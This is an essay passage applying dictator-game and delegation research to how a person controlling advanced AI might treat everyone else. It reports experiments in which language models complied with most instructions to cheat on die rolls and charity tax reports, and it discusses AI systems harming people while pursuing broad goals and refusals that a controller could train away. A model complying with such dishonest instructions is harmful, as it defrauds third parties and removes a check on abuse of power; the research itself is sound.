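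These figures imply that about 48% of the second group would choose the even split in a conflict (0.56 × 0.75 + 0.44 × 0.14), compared with 74% of the first.

Inequity aversion can't explain the drop. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator with a β of 0.6 gets an average utility of 5.2 from clicking, which leads to an even split if interests conflict (utility 5) and to $6 for the dictator and $5 for the recipient if they agree (utility 5.4). Taking the $6 without clicking gives an average utility of only 4.2, because there is an even chance of leaving the recipient with $1 (utility 3). Anyone with a β above 0.2 would give up $1 for an even split in a conflict, and would also want to know whether there was one.

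Dana, Weber and Kuang call this an "illusory preference for fairness". Spiekermann mentions a milder interpretation, from research with Weiss, that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. Others may not have paid attention.

The proportion who stayed ignorant was typical. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) collected 14 studies that used the same game, in which 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) avoided the information, although the rate ranged from 16% to 73%. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the original result under a double-blind procedure, so people were not just trying to look good to the experimenter. The effect on generosity may be smaller than the first experiment suggested. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues with 6,531 participants, found that the option to stay ignorant reduced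 altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

The number of people who choose to stay ignorant depends heavily on how the choice is presented. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to say whether they wanted to know, and fewer still when they would see the information unless they declined it. People readily click the button to see the information when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse, so laziness doesn't fully explain why they avoid it. But Grossman and Hua also list studies in Norway and studies of charitable donations that found no effect, and report that small changes in wording can have large effects.

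An AI system that always described the harm a plan would do to people might therefore restrain a controller more than one that described it only when asked. But the controller would choose which kind to use, and could avoid the information much more easily than an ordinary ruler could ignore a room full of officials.

People can also persuade themselves that fairness requires less of them. Spiekermann describes an experiment by Konow in which dictators and recipients stuffed the same number of envelopes, but the dictators earned an arbitrarily higher rate per envelope. Dictators kept 59% of the joint earnings on average. They then divided the earnings of two strangers who had also been paid unequal rates and, with nothing to gain, still favoured the one paid the higher rate. Participants who had not first divided money between themselves and someone else split the strangers' earnings evenly.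 A controller who kept most of what the AI systems produced might likewise come to believe that this was fair.

### Letting somebody else decide

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people with money to share (the principals) repeatedly either chose how much to give a recipient or hired an agent to choose. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals don't have to ask anyone to be selfish, because they can keep hiring agents who share very little.

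Delegation also shifts blame. In a 2012 experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, a dictator could choose a fair or an unfair division, or leave the choice to a second person who would also earn more from the unfair one. Recipients could then pay to punish either of them. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) summarises this and other research as showing that delegation makes people more selfish and reduces the punishment they receive. Recipients mostly punish the person who made the harmful choice.

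Blame can also fall on whoever takes the first step. In *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation* (Kraus, 2026), groups of three decision-makers chose one after another between an equal and an unequal division. Recipients mainly punished the first person to choose the unequal division, whereas recipients in an earlier version of the game most heavily punished the person whose choice settled the outcome. A ruler who starts something and leaves others to finish it may therefore still get the blame.

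Delegation doesn't always hurt recipients either. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, people could decide for themselves or pass the decision to an agent, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Selfish people may have kept it to make sure they got the money. The two results are compatible if agents are stingy mainly when they have to please the person who hires them, as a controller's subordinates would have to.

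An unchecked controller could ignore other people's blame, so it matters more whether delegation also reduces guilt. Hamman and colleagues suggest that principals hire agents partly to avoid direct responsibility, but recipients could also be paid less because the agents want to be hired again. Experiments with machines can separate these explanations, since a machine has no incentive to get rehired.

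### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can have a machine do it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, up to 60 cents for ten sixes. One group reported the rolls themselves, while three others each instructed a simple program in a different way.

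| How participants reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Picked one of three sets of examples to train the program | Picked the accurate examples | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Chose "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

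Someone who writes rules has to state the lie explicitly, for example by telling the program to report a two as a six, while someone who uses the dial can ask for profit and leave the program to produce the lie. In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages were nearly the same among those who delegated.

The dial probably exaggerates the difference. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. However, the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the average numbers reported, so the way they counted honest participants cannot fully explain the difference.

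These experiments measure cheating rather than sharing, since the extra cents came from the researchers and there was no recipient who would get less. The results are still relevant to a controller, who could give AI systems broad goals such as raising revenue or keeping order. The systems might pursue those goals by harming people in ways the controller would have been reluctant to order explicitly.

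### Dividing money through an AI system

Researchers have only recently tested delegation to AI in the dictator game itself, and the results conflict. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), dictators divided $10 and could have ChatGPT send the recipient a code needed for the payment. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and these dictators gave significantly less. In a control version, an ordinary computer program sent the code, so the researchers could separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of distance alone.

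People who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve ChatGPT. This fits the idea that they used it to avoid guilt, since more selfish people would have felt less of it.

*When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), from the German research centre RC Trust, reports early results that point the other way. Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis let people choose the rules, goals, training examples or written instructions for an AI agent. In the dictator game, people made more generous choices through the agent than when they played directly. In three other games, where both players had to decide whether to cooperate, delegation reduced cooperation.

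The results may conflict because the tasks were different. Terrucha and Köbis asked people to instruct an agent in advance, which may have led them to consider what would be fair in general, while ChatGPT mostly took over the unpleasant step of dealing with the recipient. This is a guess, and neither set of results is detailed enough to show how large the effects are. It is unclear whether AI agents make people share less.

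The evidence that people like to hand moral choices to AI is stronger. Hüholt and Szech asked people to choose between a $5 donation for one child's mosquito net and a $7 donation for vitamin supplements for seven children, and let them delegate the choice. In a large sample from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated when an AI system was available and 18.3% when another person was. Those who delegated reported feeling less responsible, and the difference was larger with AI.

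Participants also rated AI as better at moral decisions when they could delegate a decision about a real donation to it than when the donation was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech think people raised their opinion of AI to justify using it. But the choice did not affect participants' own pay, so the experiment shows a wish to avoid a difficult decision rather than to take more money.

People do not seem to judge others much more leniently for using AI. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate possible divisions of £10, using Krupka and Weber's method. Participants rated divisions less favourably when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when the person did, although the most common answers were the same. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) found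 that people received as much punishment for following selfish advice from an AI system as for following it from a human.

People may therefore prefer to hide their use of AI. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants let AI decide about 40% of the time, and did so more often when the other player would not know.

### Language models as dictators

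Controllers' own behavior may matter less if the AI systems that act for them are generous. Researchers have had language models play the dictator in dictator games, and many of the models give a lot, but the amounts vary widely between models.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) asked ten models to divide sums of 20 to 200,000 imaginary rupees, and collected 150 answers for each combination of game, stakes and starting wealth. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, almost always gave nothing as a dictator. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer was one rupee, and its written reasoning included how little it could offer without being refused. Only five of the ten models consistently gave less as dictators, when the recipient could not refuse, than they offered in the ultimatum game. The other five gave more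 as dictators, the reverse of what people do on average.

Such generosity may not come from anything like concern for the recipient. Polachek and colleagues suggest that some models give generously because their training text often emphasises fairness. The money is also imaginary, so the model loses nothing by giving it away.

*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, describes an attempt to measure a model's social preferences using three other games. OpenAI's GPT-4o behaved as if its dislike of being ahead had a weight of 0.67, compared with 0.24 for human participants. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator with a weight of 0.67 would split evenly, and one with a weight of 0.24 would keep everything. But the model's choices hardly responded to changes in the payoffs, so the 0.67 may reflect a habit of cooperating more than a preference.

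The instructions a language model receives also affect how much it gives. Whoever deploys the model, including a controller, can write its system prompt, the standing instructions that apply before any user makes a request. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) studies where altruism in these models comes from by using two system prompts for dividing $100 that differ in a single word, "generous" or "selfish".

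Chen and colleagues report that telling GPT-4o in a prompt to be purely self-interested changed its average behaviour only modestly. Further training worked much better, and a few hundred examples were enough to produce one version that pursued its own payoff and another that gave weight to a moral rule. The generosity of today's models depends on what their developers wanted, and a controller with the power to retrain them could want something else. Their generosity is therefore weak evidence of how a controller's AI systems would treat people.

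### Whether an AI system's refusal would replace a subordinate's

If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer have to worry about subordinates refusing orders, unless the systems also refused.

Köbis and colleagues compared how often people and AI systems refuse to cheat when instructed to. They had 390 participants write instructions for the die-roll task in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and such requests were no more common for machines than for people. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 human agents and to language models. They later repeated the experiment with a task in which people reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax to the Red Cross, so cheating reduced the charity's income.

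Across the two tasks, human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. The language models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

These figures may overstate how willing human subordinates are to disobey. The human agents risked losing only a small bonus, while a soldier who disobeys may risk prison or death. The agents also didn't know the people instructing them, and had no career or friendships at stake. Rulers also usually choose their subordinates. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent based on its past reports, participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

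The models might also refuse more often in a more serious case, such as an order to seize people's homes. Misreporting a die roll is trivial, and the models complied less in the tax task, which suggests that they refuse more often when a request resembles a familiar kind of wrongdoing. The experiment tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

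Adding a reminder about honesty generally made models refuse more often and cheat less. The most effective reminder was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 responded well to every version, but the three newer models still mostly cheated unless they received the explicit ban in that position. General appeals to fairness and integrity worked less well, although they would be much easier to apply to every possible task.

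A ruler who needs many different people to carry out an order has more chances to fail than one who uses copies of a single AI model. Suppose an order needs five officials, each of whom would comply with a probability of 40%, independently of the others. The chance that all five comply is about 1% (0.4 to the fifth power). Real officials influence each other, so the true chance would be higher, but each is still another person who might refuse. Five copies of the same AI model would probably respond alike, so if one complied, the rest would be likely to comply too. This similarity could also protect the population, because a model that reliably refused an order would refuse it everywhere, and a ruler could not get round it by finding a more obedient copy.

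Whether such prohibitions would stop a controller depends mostly on who can change the model. In these experiments, the researchers added the prohibitions and the participants could not remove them. A head of state who used AI systems from a company they did not control would be in a similar position, and if those systems refused reliably, they could be a stronger check than people who might refuse. But somebody who controlled the training could remove the refusals, which a ruler cannot do in the same way with soldiers.

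An AI system that objected but then obeyed would be a weaker check. It could still make it harder for the controller to stay deliberately ignorant, because its objection would tell the controller what the order would do. But in the experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, a quarter of the dictators who learned that the recipient would get only $1 still took the extra dollar.

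## Who receives: in-groups, out-groups and distance

In most of the experiments described so far, dictators knew almost nothing about the recipient. An unchecked controller of advanced AI would have friends, relatives, a nationality and probably political allies and enemies, and could find out which side everyone else was on. People tend to treat members of their own group (the in-group) better than outsiders (the out-group). The average gift to an anonymous stranger may therefore be too low an estimate of what the controller would give allies, and too high an estimate of what everyone else would get.

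### Groups based on almost nothing

Psychologists can produce this favouritism without any real division between people. In the minimal-group method, which Henri Tajfel and colleagues introduced in 1971, experimenters divide strangers into two groups by something trivial, such as which paintings they prefer. The members never meet. Each participant then divides money between two other people, knowing only which group each belongs to. Participants can't keep any of the money, so favouring their own group costs them nothing, and on average they give its members more.

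Chen and Li (2009), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, tested whether the favouritism persists when the decider's own pay is at stake. They showed participants at the University of Michigan five pairs of paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, and grouped them by which artist they preferred. Group members used an online chat to help each other identify two more paintings, and each person divided tokens between two others. Then everybody played two-person games in which their choices affected their own earnings. Participants in a control condition played only these games and were not put into groups.

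When participants divided tokens between one insider and one outsider, they gave the insider more, by 32% to 38% of the total. Out of $2, the insider got about $1.35 and the outsider about 65 cents.

For the two-person games, Chen and Li estimated how much weight (w) people put on the other person's money:

satisfaction = w × (other person's money) + (1 − w) × (own money)

When the decider is ahead, this is Fehr and Schmidt's formula for two people, with w in place of β. The decider would give up a dollar only if the other person gained at least (1 − w)/w dollars.

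| Other person | w when the decider is ahead | Gain needed to justify giving up $1 |
|---|---|---|
| In-group | 0.474 | $1.11 |
| No groups (control) | 0.427 | $1.34 |
| Out-group | 0.323 | $2.10 |

An outsider therefore had to gain nearly twice as much as an insider before the average participant would make the same sacrifice. But participants still gave some weight to outsiders, even though they had nothing to gain from them.

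Participants varied widely around these averages. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 39% and 56% made different choices for insiders and outsiders. Removing the chat and the token task did not significantly change that proportion, nor did replacing the paintings with coloured slips of paper that participants drew at random.

A label alone doesn't always have this effect when people's own money is at stake. Chen and Li cite an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which people cooperated equally often with insiders and outsiders until the researchers made the groups more prominent.

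### How common the favouritism is

Two large reviews suggest that favouritism is real but modest, and that many experiments don't find it. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, found that people cooperated more with members of their own group, by 0.32 standard deviations on average. The difference was 0.42 in games where people depended on each other's choices, but only 0.19 in dictator games and others without such dependence. If gifts have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, the rough figure used earlier for stakes, 0.19 standard deviations is about five points of the endowment.

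People may favour insiders partly because they expect favours in return. That would explain why the difference is smaller in dictator games, and why Balliet and colleagues found more favouritism when both people knew they were in the same group. An unchecked controller would not need favours from anyone, so the dictator-game figure of 0.19 is probably more relevant than 0.42.

Lane (2016), in *Discrimination in the laboratory*, collected 441 results from 77 economics studies. In roughly a third of the results, groups discriminated significantly against each other. The rest did not all show equal treatment, because a small experiment can miss a real bias, and in experiments on gender, people significantly favoured the opposite sex.

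People discriminated more between groups invented in the laboratory than between ethnic groups or nationalities. In *On the social inappropriateness of discrimination*, Barr, Lane and Nosenzo (2017) suggest that people discriminate less when they consider it less socially appropriate. Participants divided money between two others, who were grouped either by whether they were British or Chinese or by the colour of a ball they had drawn from a bag. Few participants discriminated in either version, but more did so by ball colour. Other participants rated the choices using Krupka and Weber's method, and considered it less appropriate to discriminate by nationality than by ball colour.

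This suggests that social norms limit some of the favouritism people would otherwise show towards their compatriots. If so, these norms protect people only from favouritism based on divisions that are already treated with suspicion. A controller might divide people in a new way, such as by whether they helped build the AI systems, and there might be no strong norm against favouritism on that basis.

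Lane finds that people discriminate much more when dividing money between two others than in any other kind of decision. This is the study's most worrying result for people outside a controller's circle. Most dictators want some of the money for themselves, which limits how much they can give even to friends. A controller who already had more than they could ever use would mostly be choosing between other people. The gap of about a third in Chen and Li's token task might then be a better guide to the controller's behaviour than the five-point difference in dictator games, although Barr and colleagues' experiment shows that people do not always discriminate when choosing between others.

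### Former enemies in Bosnia

Real groups can have a history that no laboratory could create. Whitt and Wilson (2007), in *The Dictator Game, Fairness and Ethnicity in Postwar Bosnia*, ran dictator games with 681 Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims), Croats and Serbs in 2003 and 2004. The war there had ended about eight years earlier, after killing an estimated 250,000 people and driving over two million from their homes.

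Each participant received 10 Bosnian marks, worth about $5.50, in a country where most people earned between $5 and $10 a day. As in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, blank slips of paper disguised how much money each envelope held. The recipient's envelope showed their ethnicity and the part of the country they lived in. Participants made one decision for somebody of their own ethnicity and then another for somebody from one of the other two groups.

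| Average gift out of 10 marks | To Bosniaks | To Croats | To Serbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Bosniaks | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.39 |
| From Croats | 1.99 | 2.45 | 1.86 |
| From Serbs | 2.39 | 2.25 | 2.95 |

Participants gave an average of 2.90 marks to their own group and 2.23 to the others, about 23% less. The share who split the money evenly was 25% with their own group and 18% with the others. Fifty-five percent of participants gave the same amount to both, though nearly a third of those gave nothing to either.

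The differences between givers were nearly as large as the effect of ethnicity. Croats gave other Croats 2.45 marks, hardly more than Bosniaks gave Serbs.

Everybody decided about their own group first, which may have affected the results. Some people may have given less the second time just because they had already given once, and others may have repeated the first amount to avoid looking prejudiced. But the choices did reflect people's attitudes, because those who felt unsafe around the other group gave it less. Perhaps a controller with nothing to fear from outsiders would be less hostile to them.

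Whitt later had people in Bosnia divide ten units of money between two other people of random ethnicity, the type of decision in which Lane found the most discrimination. A surprisingly large number still split it evenly.

Whitt and Wilson see their results as a hopeful sign for reconciliation. They suspect that the violence had more to do with institutions and political leaders than with ordinary people's hatred of each other. The results are less hopeful as evidence about AI, because a controller would be a leader. If people can share money with former enemies a few years after a war that their leaders did much to cause, ordinary people's fairness is weak evidence of how leaders will behave.

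### Clans, names and political sides

Bystanders also favour their own group. Chen and Li describe an experiment by Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006) with members of two clans in Papua New Guinea. The dictator had 10 kina, the local currency, to share with a recipient who had nothing. A third person had 5 kina and could spend one or two of them to punish the dictator, who lost three kina for each one spent. The researchers varied which clan each person came from.

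Third parties did much more to protect recipients who belonged to their own clan, whichever clan the dictator came from. Dictators expected third parties from their own clan to be lenient, and they broke the sharing norm more often when the third party was a fellow clan member. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people frequently punished favouritism if they belonged to the group it disadvantaged, but mostly did not if they belonged to the favoured group or a neutral one.

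If the same happened around a controller, people close to the controller would tolerate the neglect of outsiders. The outsiders would object most and have the least power to change it.

People sometimes discriminate against a group because they distrust it, not because they care less about it. In a study of Jewish students in Israel, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) varied whether the partner's name was typical of people of European origin or of Asian and African origin. Students entrusted less money to men of Asian and African origin, apparently because they expected these men to return less, but did not give them significantly less in a dictator game. Neither a dictator nor a controller needs to trust the recipient, so this kind of discrimination should affect their choices less. Researchers in Uganda likewise found that people were no more altruistic towards members of their own ethnic group.

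Some people favour their own group much more than others do, and those who favour their own political side also tend to favour their own side when the groups are arbitrary. *Groupy vs. NonGroupy Social Preferences* (2016) calls such people "groupy" and reports that they were more common in American counties where manufacturing's share of jobs had fallen most. A single controller of advanced AI could be groupy.

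### Favouring one's own and harming others

When someone gives $4 to an insider and $2 to an outsider, it isn't clear whether the insider got a bonus or the outsider a penalty. To find out, researchers need to know what the same person would give somebody from neither group.

Abbink and Harris (2019) had dictators in Thailand divide a large sum between themselves and three groups of about 20 recipients: supporters of two rival political movements and people who supported neither. Dictators from the political movements gave more to their own side than to the neutral group, and gave their rivals the least. When the researchers used artificial groups instead, dictators favoured their own group but did not single out another for worse treatment. The worse treatment of rivals therefore seems to come from real rivalry rather than from group labels alone.

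Balliet and colleagues conclude from their larger collection of studies that discrimination comes from favouring insiders rather than from hostility to outsiders. In Chen and Li's experiment, however, about two thirds of the gap between insiders and outsiders came from treating outsiders worse. Compared with the control group, the weight on another person's money rose by 0.047 for insiders and fell by 0.104 for outsiders. Average earnings were also lower between members of different groups than in sessions without groups. But caring less about somebody is different from wanting to hurt them, and deciders who were ahead still put a weight of 0.323 on an outsider's money.

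The weight that participants put on an outsider's money became negative, at −0.112, when the outsider had more than they did. By Chen and Li's formula, the average participant would then have given up $1 to destroy about $10 of the outsider's money (1.112 divided by 0.112). This is a weak desire to harm, and it would rarely apply to a controller, who would have more than almost everyone. It might apply between rival controllers.

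People may be more reluctant to discriminate when distributing something unpleasant. Buhl (1999), in *Positive-Negative Asymmetry in Social Discrimination*, pooled minimal-group experiments and found a difference between handing out good and bad things, though people favoured their own group in both cases. The reluctance also depends on who is deciding. In experiments where people could help their own group with or without hurting another, those who generally cared about others favoured their group only when this did not harm outsiders, while more selfish people favoured it either way.

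A controller could seriously harm outsiders just by neglecting them. In a dictator game, a recipient who gets nothing is no worse off than before the experiment. But if a controller owned nearly everything that people needed to live, giving outsiders nothing could be as bad for them as an attack, even if the controller felt no hostility and saw the decision as looking after friends.

### How concern falls with distance

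People don't divide others only into insiders and outsiders. They usually care more about a sibling than a colleague, and more about a colleague than someone they have never met. The psychologists Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin proposed a formula for this, which they called social discounting:

v = V / (1 + kN)

Jones and Rachlin asked people to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, then to choose between money for themselves and money for somebody at a particular place on the list. V is the sum the other person would receive, and N is that person's rank in closeness, starting at 1 for the closest. v is the most the decider would give up so that the other person could have V, and k measures how quickly concern falls with distance.

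Suppose k is 0.05 and the other person would receive $75:

| Recipient | Rank (N) | Most the decider would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 5 | $60.00 |
| Acquaintance | 50 | $21.43 |
| Stranger | 1,000 | $1.47 |
| More distant stranger | 1,000,000 | $0.0015 |

If the formula is applied to everyone alive and the value of each gift simply adds up, a person with a k of 0.05 would give up only about $396 in total for all eight billion people to receive a dollar each. About 9% of that $396 would be for the 100 people closest to them.

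This calculation is only rough, because Jones and Rachlin fitted the formula to hypothetical choices. Their list also stopped at 100 people, so the last two rows of the table extend the curve far beyond the data.

The formula also fits badly with what dictators do. Since v is always smaller than V, it implies that nobody would give up a dollar so that someone else could have a dollar, even a close friend. Yet most dictators give real money to strangers at that rate. Perhaps taking part in the same experiment brings a stranger closer, or perhaps fairness matters more than closeness once someone has to divide money with a particular person. A controller deciding what to do about billions of people would not face any of them in that way, so the formula may be more accurate about people the controller never thinks about than about those who get the controller's attention.

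### Recipients who are poor or deserving

Dictators give more when they have reason to think the recipient needs the money. Eckel and Grossman (1996) used a double-blind procedure to compare gifts to an anonymous student with gifts to the American Red Cross. The average gift was about a tenth of the endowment for the student and about three tenths for the Red Cross. The Red Cross is more distant than a fellow student by most measures, so need, or trust in the charity's work, outweighed distance.

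Need may also reduce favouritism between groups. Chen and Li describe a study of Vietnamese villages by Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen, in which members of the Vietnamese majority and a rich Chinese minority favoured their own groups when dealing with each other, but not when dealing with the Khmer, a poor minority. The Khmer strongly favoured their own group. Poverty is one plausible reason for the difference, though the groups also differed in other ways.

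If these results carried over, an unchecked controller would give more to people who had lost their income to AI than to those still comfortable. But dictators in these experiments are presented with a recipient or a charity and must decide at once. In everyday life, people know that others are poor and can easily put off helping them.

Dictators give more to recipients who have done something to earn a share, which could make things worse for the people who most need help. Most adults today can point to work they do or have done, but if AI systems did nearly all the work, few people could claim to have earned any of what those systems produced. A controller might still think that everybody had contributed, for example because developers trained the systems on the writing of millions of people. But dictators are quite good at finding a view of fairness that suits them, so the controller could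 also decide that only the investors and engineers had contributed.

### Who would belong to the controller's group

Nationality is an obvious candidate for the controller's in-group. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, show that people in many countries cooperate more with compatriots than with foreigners. A controller who favoured a country of 100 million people would favour about one person in 80. In most laboratory experiments, the in-group is a large share of the participants, so a bias that seems mild there could leave out nearly everyone if a controller had it.

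The controller's dependence on other people could also affect whom they count as part of their in-group. A ruler who needs soldiers, taxpayers and workers has a reason to include millions of them. Without that need, the group might shrink to family, friends and a few loyal colleagues. It could also grow, because a person who depends on no particular country or party has less reason to favour one. In-group bias is smaller in games where players don't depend on each other, which gives some support to this second possibility, but those players still need other people outside the game.

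Chen and Li's participants treated strangers differently because of a coloured slip of paper, so group boundaries are evidently easy to move. The researchers handed out the slips, but a controller would choose the groups, and most of the people in them would be strangers to the controller and of no practical use. A controller who saw all of humanity as their own group might treat those people much as dictators in the experiments treat insiders. A controller who reserved that treatment for a few hundred allies could be very generous to them and still leave almost everyone else with nothing.

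## Whether rich and powerful people choose differently

Most of the dictators and robbers in these experiments were students, and hardly any participants were unusually rich or powerful. An unchecked controller of advanced AI would more likely start out as the head of a company or a state. Such people might choose differently from students. Selfish people may be more likely to seek and gain power, which researchers call selection, or holding power may itself make people more selfish.

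### Millionaires and misdelivered letters

Rich people are easier to study than powerful ones. In *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015), Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy had Dutch people with at least €1 million in the bank divide money with people on low incomes. *No Evidence that Economic Inequality Moderates the Effect of Income on Generosity* (Schmukle, Korndörfer and Egloff, 2019) reports that the millionaires gave more than any group in earlier studies. They were also more generous in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, the reverse of what most people do. Perhaps they treated the ultimatum game as a negotiation and the dictator game as charity.

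The millionaires gave more to people who had no power over them, which is probably the most hopeful result for anyone worried about a controller of AI. But an amount that matters to a student hardly matters to a millionaire, and the millionaires knew that researchers would see what they gave.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, avoided both problems. They picked 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city, with average wealth of about €2.5 million and €27,000 respectively. Wearing the mail company's uniform, they put a letter addressed to someone else in each household's mailbox. The partly transparent envelope showed a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, along with €5 or €20. The money was a banknote in half the letters and a bank-transfer card in the rest. Only the grandson could use the card,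 so neither rich nor poor households could gain by keeping it.

| Contents of the letter | Rich households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 77% | 28% |
| Bank-transfer card | 86% | 48% |

Cash lowered the return rate of poor households by 20 percentage points and that of rich households by only nine, partly because poor households needed the money more. Poor households also returned fewer letters the longer it had been since payday, which suggests that money worries affected them in another way. After adjusting for this and for the distance to the nearest mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found that rich households were 31 points more likely to return a letter with a transfer card.

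The researchers also checked several more mundane explanations. Nearly all the poor tenants they surveyed knew how to return a letter, and the local postal workers were not stealing the money. When the researchers offered €20 for posting an envelope, 60% of poor households and 69% of rich ones posted it. Many poor households could therefore manage the task when they were paid for it.

Most of the rich households in this experiment returned a stranger's cash even though nobody was watching. But as with the lost wallets, the money clearly belonged to a particular person, and returning it took about three minutes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the same households would share a windfall of their own. They also were not powerful, and a fortune of €2.5 million is tiny compared with that of anyone likely to control advanced AI.

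### Whether inequality makes the rich less generous

A controller who owned nearly everything would live in an extremely unequal society. Côté, House and Willer (2015), in *High economic inequality leads higher-income individuals to be less generous*, analysed a survey in which 1,498 Americans could give something away. *Pro-Diversity Beliefs and the Diverse Person's Burden* describes the task as a dictator game with ten raffle tickets. In the most unequal states, higher-income people gave less than lower-income people, while in the most equal states they gave more. Côté, House and Willer suggested that inequality makes rich people feel entitled to what they have.

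Real states differ in many ways besides inequality, so Côté and colleagues also ran an experiment with 704 people. They portrayed each participant's home state as either very unequal or fairly equal. Richer participants gave less than poorer ones only among those told their state was very unequal.

This finding has not held up. Schmukle and colleagues did not find the same pattern in the charitable donations of 27,714 American households, an economic game with 1,334 Germans, or volunteering by 30,985 people in 30 countries. The American households with higher incomes donated a larger share of their income, and inequality in their state made no detectable difference. The sample was large enough that an effect of the original size would almost certainly have shown up.

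The experiment by Côté and colleagues also failed to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated it and 25 other online studies with samples that were on average 3.5 times as large as the originals. Fourteen of the 26 replicated.

Suss (2023), in *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high*, even found the reverse pattern when measuring inequality between neighbours in the United States and Britain. Von Hermanni and Tutić (2019), in *Does economic inequality moderate the effect of class on prosocial behavior?*, cast doubt on the proposed reason. They found that people of higher social class in Europe feel more entitled, but that this link is weaker in more unequal countries.

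So there is little reason to expect extreme inequality alone to make a controller stingy. But none of these studies involved inequality close to what a controller would create, and a controller could feel entitled for other reasons, such as having built the AI systems.

### Students on their way to the top

Future leaders are easier to recruit for experiments than current ones. *The distributional preferences of an elite* (Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues, 2015) compared 208 students at Yale Law School, whose graduates include presidents and Supreme Court justices, with a broad sample of Americans. That sample had 309 people aged 40 or under, according to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015).

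The researchers varied the cost of giving in their version of the dictator game. Sometimes each dollar the dictator gave up was worth $10 to the recipient, and sometimes only ten cents. This let them separate selfishness from the preference for a larger total over an equal division. A dictator who cares equally about both people but wants the largest total will give away everything when a dollar becomes $10, and nothing when it becomes ten cents. One who wants equality will leave both people with the same amount, even if that wastes most of the money.

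In an interview for Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill*, Fisman said that more than 30% of the Yale students kept nearly everything in every decision, compared with a little over 15% of the broad sample. About 80% of the Yale students leaned towards a larger total over equality, compared with just under half of the broad sample. More than 90% of them called themselves Democrats, so party loyalty does not explain that preference.

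The difference in selfishness may not be real. *Are elites really less fair-minded?* reports a critical replication, which found that Fisman and colleagues had elite participants play interactive versions of the game while the others played the standard one. When both groups played under standard rules, the elite tended to be less selfish, but the difference was not significant.

The preference for a larger total looks better supported, because a newer study found something similar with a different method. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, asked 271 business students at Cornell University to divide $6 between two workers. One worker had won all of it, either by doing better at a task or by winning a coin toss. The students could keep none of the money, so their choices reflected their view of fairness rather than greed.

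When a coin flip decided the winner, the students left the loser with about $1.70 on average, compared with about $2.10 in earlier studies of ordinary Americans. When performance decided, the amounts were closer, at roughly $1.20 for the students and $1.30 for the other Americans. (These amounts are calculated from the measure of inequality that Preuss and colleagues report, assuming the loser never got more than the winner.) The students also redistributed much less when every dollar taken from the winner gave the loser only 50 cents, while people in representative American samples hardly responded to that cost.

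A controller with these preferences could neglect people without being selfish. If AI systems could produce much more with an acre of land or a power station than people could, a controller who cared mainly about total output might see sharing those resources with people as a waste. The same controller would give freely when others gained much more than the controller gave up, as the Yale students tended to do when each dollar they gave up became $10 for the recipient. How such a controller treated people would depend partly on whether the controller valued output for its own sake or for what it did for people.

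### Getting power and holding it

If powerful people behave badly, it is hard to tell whether power changed them or they were always like that. The best way to find out is to compare people who differ only in whether they got power.

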